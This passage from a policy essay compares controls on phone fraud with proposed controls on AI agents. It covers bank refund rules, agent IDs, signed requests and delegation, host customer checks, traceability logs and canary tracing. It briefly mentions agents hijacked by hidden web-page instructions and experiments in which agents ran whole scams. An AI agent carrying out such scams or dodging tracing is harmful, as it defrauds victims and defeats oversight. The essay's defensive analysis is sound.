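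Australia's Scams Prevention Framework would cover more of the companies a scam passes through. It will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, as ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* explains. The framework carries civil penalties of up to A$50 million per violation and lets victims sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Automatic refunds were still out for consultation in June, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework's effect can later be compared with reported losses in 2024, which were at least A$2.03 billion according to ANAO, the national audit office.

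### Did making banks pay reduce fraud?

The British figures are the best evidence that it did. Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with 2023 and estimated that losses fell by £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Industry figures show more claims in 2025, but they count claims when banks close them. Some investment scams take more than a year to come to light, so the 2025 figures can include payments made much earlier.

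The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best clue to its effect is that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The largest cut among the five with the lowest rates was 23%.

PSR calls this pattern a clear sign that the incentives work, but it is weaker evidence than that because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway and firms with poor controls had the most room to improve. Interviews still support the regulator's view. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the new duty "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

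British firms paid out about the same total in refunds under the policy as before, although critics call it an "expensive refund mechanism" (Payment Expert, *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'*, 2026). The total stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention.

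There is little sign so far that refunds made customers careless. Firms refused only about 3% of claims for lack of care, although some told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt the effect, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed. Customers may become less careful as the policy becomes better known. In its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), the Australian Banking Association asks for rules that keep customers careful and don't make Australia more attractive to scammers.

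Blocking and delaying payments does some harm, though apparently not much yet. Frontier Economics found that Britain's instant transfers kept growing even as risky payments faced more obstacles. Freezing a whole account could do more harm. When Singapore gave police new powers in September 2026 to have scam accounts disabled, members of parliament worried that innocent people might lose access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

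The critics' strongest point is that some fraud has probably moved to international payments, which the rule excludes. British losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the policy caused that whole increase, the extra losses would cancel more than half of the £73 million fall. After allowing for this shift, late reports and firms' costs, Frontier Economics puts the result between a net cost of £4 million a year and a net benefit of £8 million. It expects the true figure to be positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but the policy's costs and benefits are much closer than the 21% fall suggests.

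These gaps affect the voice-cloning cases described earlier. The rule would not have covered Del Mastro even if she had lived in Britain, because she wired the money abroad. Massimo Moratti's payment also went abroad, and Arup is far too large a company to qualify.

British phone companies and online platforms also pay nothing under the rule, even when the scam began on their services. Banks are the right place to start because they can block the payment, but phone companies would have a reason to stop scam calls if they had to share the loss. PSR (2026) planned to open a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

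## Which of these lessons carry over to other AI agents?

Identity checks on other AI agents would probably have the same main weakness as those on the phone network, which is that someone with a harmful purpose can hold a valid identity. Limits on payments and other risky actions seem more likely to carry over. The comparison with phone fraud is least useful for rare, catastrophic misuse, because society may not get repeated chances to learn from its mistakes.

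An AI agent in this wider sense is software that carries out tasks such as booking a flight or writing a program, usually by operating websites and other software. Several of the controls that researchers and standards bodies have proposed for these agents closely resemble the phone controls.

| Proposal for AI agents | Phone counterpart | Main weakness on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, signed requests and signed delegation | Caller ID signing | A scammer can rent a number and get a correct signature |
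| Customer checks by companies that host agents | Customer checks by phone companies | Customers can lie about their purpose, and banned companies can return |
| Activity logs | Traceback | Investigators often find the source after the calls have ended |
| A duty to disclose that an agent is a machine | AI-voice disclosure | Scammers leave the notice out |

### Identifiers and signed requests

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as who runs the system and what incidents it has caused. One of their examples is a phone scam:

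1. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies.
2. Each sub-agent gives the phone company its ID, which links to the original agent's ID.
3. The phone company stores the ID with its record of the call.
4. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

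Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agent at home. To counter this, they suggest that phone companies demand an ID before providing a line. But a phone company would first have to know that the customer was using an agent, which a scammer wouldn't disclose.

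The closest equivalent to caller ID signing already in use is Web Bot Auth, a method for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. As with caller ID, the signature is made with a private key. Each request includes a web address where the software's operator publishes the public key for checking the signature.

According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, published the proposal in May 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and calls its version experimental. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on payment schemes that use the same foundation. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted the draft standard on 1 September 2026, by which time companies were already using it.

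Two of the phone network's problems should be smaller for AI agents that use the web. An agent's signature travels inside the web request and can pass through intermediaries intact, whereas older phone lines strip signatures out. Operators also don't grade themselves, so they can't falsely claim an A rating.

Signing AI agents' web requests leaves the problem of rented numbers unsolved. Meunier and Major (2026) state in their draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that a valid signature doesn't reveal who runs an agent or show that it is harmless and has permission for what it asks. New web addresses are also cheap, so an operator could shed a bad reputation by switching to a new one, much as robocallers discard phone numbers. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. It should work well for that, but it would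 be a mistake to treat it as a control on misuse.

Other schemes for identifying AI agents could still use trust grades. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a sample token that lists an agent's trust level as "verified". If agents' operators paid the company that issued these tokens, that company would have the same conflict of interest Lingo Telecom had when it graded its own customer's calls.

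*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how certification failed at TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it. Phone grades have been more reliable, since calls graded A are still less likely to be robocalls than calls graded B or C.

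### Signed delegation

A website may also need to know whether a person has authorised an agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital tokens for this. The first identifies the user and the second the agent. The user signs the third, which links the other two, lists what the agent may do and can include an expiry date. A travel site could check all three before selling the agent a ticket, and refuse any purchase above the user's spending limit.

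A signed delegation would be useful when an agent makes a mistake or someone hijacks it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The hijacker could still misuse the agent, but only within the limits the user had signed. It would not stop a scammer who owns the agent, because the scammer can sign a genuine delegation, and all three tokens would be valid even though the purpose was fraud.

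Requiring a delegation token from every agent would not necessarily protect a victim's bank account either. In the scam tests by Fang and colleagues, the agent logged in with the victim's own password and security code, so a bank with this requirement would have had to detect that software was operating the browser.

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, warns that some agents will be indistinguishable from ordinary customers. In addition to checks on agents that identify themselves, he therefore recommends limits on the action itself, including a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A cap, like a bank's delay on a suspicious payment, works whether a human or a machine is in control. A request for confirmation is weaker against scams, because a victim who trusts the caller will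 confirm.

Signed delegation is less advanced than signed requests. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one service access to another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program then deals with one service. An agent may act hours after the person consents and use several services. If it reuses the person's token, a service can't tell the agent from the person.

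NIST, the US standards agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 to ask for comments on a possible project. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations use internally and leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. Starting with internal agents is sensible, but it leaves out the agents that a scammer would send. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST's next steps were still a conference topic in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

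### Customer checks by agent hosts

A host is a company that runs a model or an agent for its customers. Proposals for hosts resemble the duties of phone companies, which are to identify their customers, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. South and colleagues mention similar proposals for companies that rent out computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

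Customers could lie to a host about their purpose as easily as they lie to a phone company. But a host may be able to read the agent's instructions and see what it does, while a phone company normally sees only phone numbers and call lengths. A host that used this information could probably catch more fraud than a phone company, though honest customers would lose some privacy.

A careless agent host would be harder to exclude than a careless phone company. There seems to be no equivalent of the FCC's database for agent hosts, and no rule that websites must refuse hosts removed from one. Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified, but that is one company's programme, and websites decide for themselves how to treat unsigned requests.

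People who run their own agents also leave a bigger gap in misuse controls on the web than on the phone. A scammer running a free model on a home computer needs a phone company to place a call, but only an internet connection to use a website. Hosts' checks are mostly voluntary so far.

### Logs that lead back to a person

Traceback depends on phone companies having matching records of a call and a duty to answer investigators quickly. An agent that uses three online services may leave three logs with nothing to connect them, and the services have no duty to answer investigators quickly.

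Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to work on a common record format that would link what the user wanted, who delegated authority to whom and what the agent did, even across organisations. IETF records show that the organisation declined the request in July 2026. The subject got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco, but the IETF agenda describes it as a preliminary discussion, not a working group, so a finished standard is some way off.

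*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the AI company searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to remove them. For hostile users who might try, the researchers hide the signal in the meaning of the text, so that it survives rewording and removing it makes the agent worse at its task.

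A similar method might work on voice agents. Someone who receives a call could say an unusual sentence, and the AI companies could search their transcripts for it. Like traceback, this starts from the victim's end of the call and doesn't depend on accurate caller ID. But it only works if the company keeps transcripts and is willing to search them, so it wouldn't find someone running a model at home.

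Agent logs would also be much more revealing than call records. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need all of this information, but a detailed log could put it in one place. Linking a person's agents across different services would make the problem worse.

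Even a perfect log doesn't undo the harm. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which would void or reverse an agent's actions. That is feasible for a hotel booking but much harder for stolen money, as British banks' low recovery rate suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour is less mature.

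### Would agents have a reason to identify themselves?

Disclosure has gone further in law than the other three kinds of control. The disclosure duty in the EU's AI Act already applies to text agents as well as voice agents, but it doesn't give people the ID that Chan and colleagues want. A scammer can leave out the notice in a chat as easily as on a call.

People may hang up on a caller that says it is a machine, but a website can reward an agent for identifying itself. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes "agent channels", separate routes into a service that could offer simpler pages and higher usage limits. The 2024 paper suggests letting agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.

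Websites may not welcome AI agents. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement. If shops respond by blocking agents that identify themselves, honest operators will have a reason to disguise their agents as human customers. Disclosure on the web therefore depends partly on whether businesses can make money from agents, and we can't learn that from the phone record.

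### Should developers or their targets stop misuse?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Their main example is a phishing email. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They propose strengthening defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

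In phone fraud, for example, a model that produces a polite sentence about a suspicious payment may have no information showing that the caller ID is false or that the "safe account" belongs to a thief. The bank can at least see where the money is going.

The strongest argument for acting earlier is that a few developers and hosts serve a very large number of users. If one of them blocks a fraudulent customer, it protects everyone that customer would have called, including people whose banks and phone companies are careless. Downstream, thousands of organisations have to build their own defences, and criminals will target the organisations with the weakest ones. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

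The two sides disagree less than a reader might guess from the titles. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to relying on a model's own refusals, but they accept that it should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. They also think a host can detect misuse much more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request. One call script from a "fraud department" may be innocent, but scripts for twenty different banks from one account are suspicious. They would require everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

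The evidence from phone fraud supports them on refusals, which did not prevent the deceptive calls in either of the main experiments. The evidence on hosts is less clear. Britain's refund rule for banks is the best-measured success, but no government has imposed a similar duty on voice companies or agent platforms, and outsiders have hardly tested these companies' monitoring. Many suppliers did little to prevent misuse, so their record does not show how much they could achieve.

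British banks also had a financial reason to improve, whereas a developer usually loses nothing when someone misuses its model. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse, and mention the legal principle of giving responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That may be the bank for a fraudulent transfer, but it may well be the host for an agent that attacks thousands of poorly protected computers at once.

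### A licensed network and an open one

US phone companies have to register with a regulator, and they share one numbering system. The web has neither. Several organisations are developing ways to name or identify agents. *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (Decentralized Identity Foundation, 2026) describes one, and *Verifiable identity for AI agents* (Agent Name Service) describes another, whose specifications are still drafts. Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet, joined another project in July, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026).

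This makes it harder to copy the phone controls, although there is less confusion than the number of schemes suggests. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between two of the main standards bodies than one might expect, because they are mostly working on different problems. A single identity system would also make it easier to track people through their agents.

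Some other AI agents also have to pass through a licensed network. An agent that spends money needs a bank or a card company, whatever identity it uses online, so controls on payments could carry over almost unchanged. Those controls wouldn't stop an agent that steals files or spreads false information. For such agents, the nearest equivalent of a phone company may be a large private intermediary such as Cloudflare, which can block traffic to many websites but doesn't have a regulator's legal powers or duties.

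### Frequent fraud and rare catastrophe

Phone fraud is terrible for its victims, but it is common and each theft is usually small compared with the economy, so a country can try a rule, count the losses and change the rule. Some people worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down essential services. Trial and error would be too dangerous a way to learn to control those risks.

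A control that works well against fraud can be inadequate against catastrophic misuse. If criminals try 1,000 thefts of $500 each, a control that stops 90% of attempts cuts the losses from $500,000 to $50,000, which most people would consider a success. But if there are 20 independent attempts at a catastrophe, the chance that at least one gets past the same control is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even a control that stops 99% of attempts would leave an 18% chance.

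Such a control is also hard to measure. Even if it stopped all of the first 20 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A bank can get a much better estimate from a month of ordinary fraud.

One reply is that people can learn from tests before a disaster happens. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside experts to build realistic attacks and use the results as an early warning. This has already happened with phone fraud. Before there was good evidence of criminals using AI agents for scams, experiments showed that the agents could carry out whole scams. But a test can't reproduce every part of a biological attack, and a realistic test could itself be dangerous.

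Another reply is that AI may spread slowly enough to allow time for learning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, and its examples include a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. This is more reassuring about hospital accidents than about misuse because, as Chan and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, unreliability and poor oversight may put off legitimate users without stopping a determined attacker.

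The most persuasive reply is that a catastrophe usually takes several steps, and each is a chance to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a bioterrorist who has the information must still obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it, all of which are hard. If a single control stops 90% of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, but adding two equally effective, independent controls would cut that chance to about 2%. Real controls are rarely independent, though, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.
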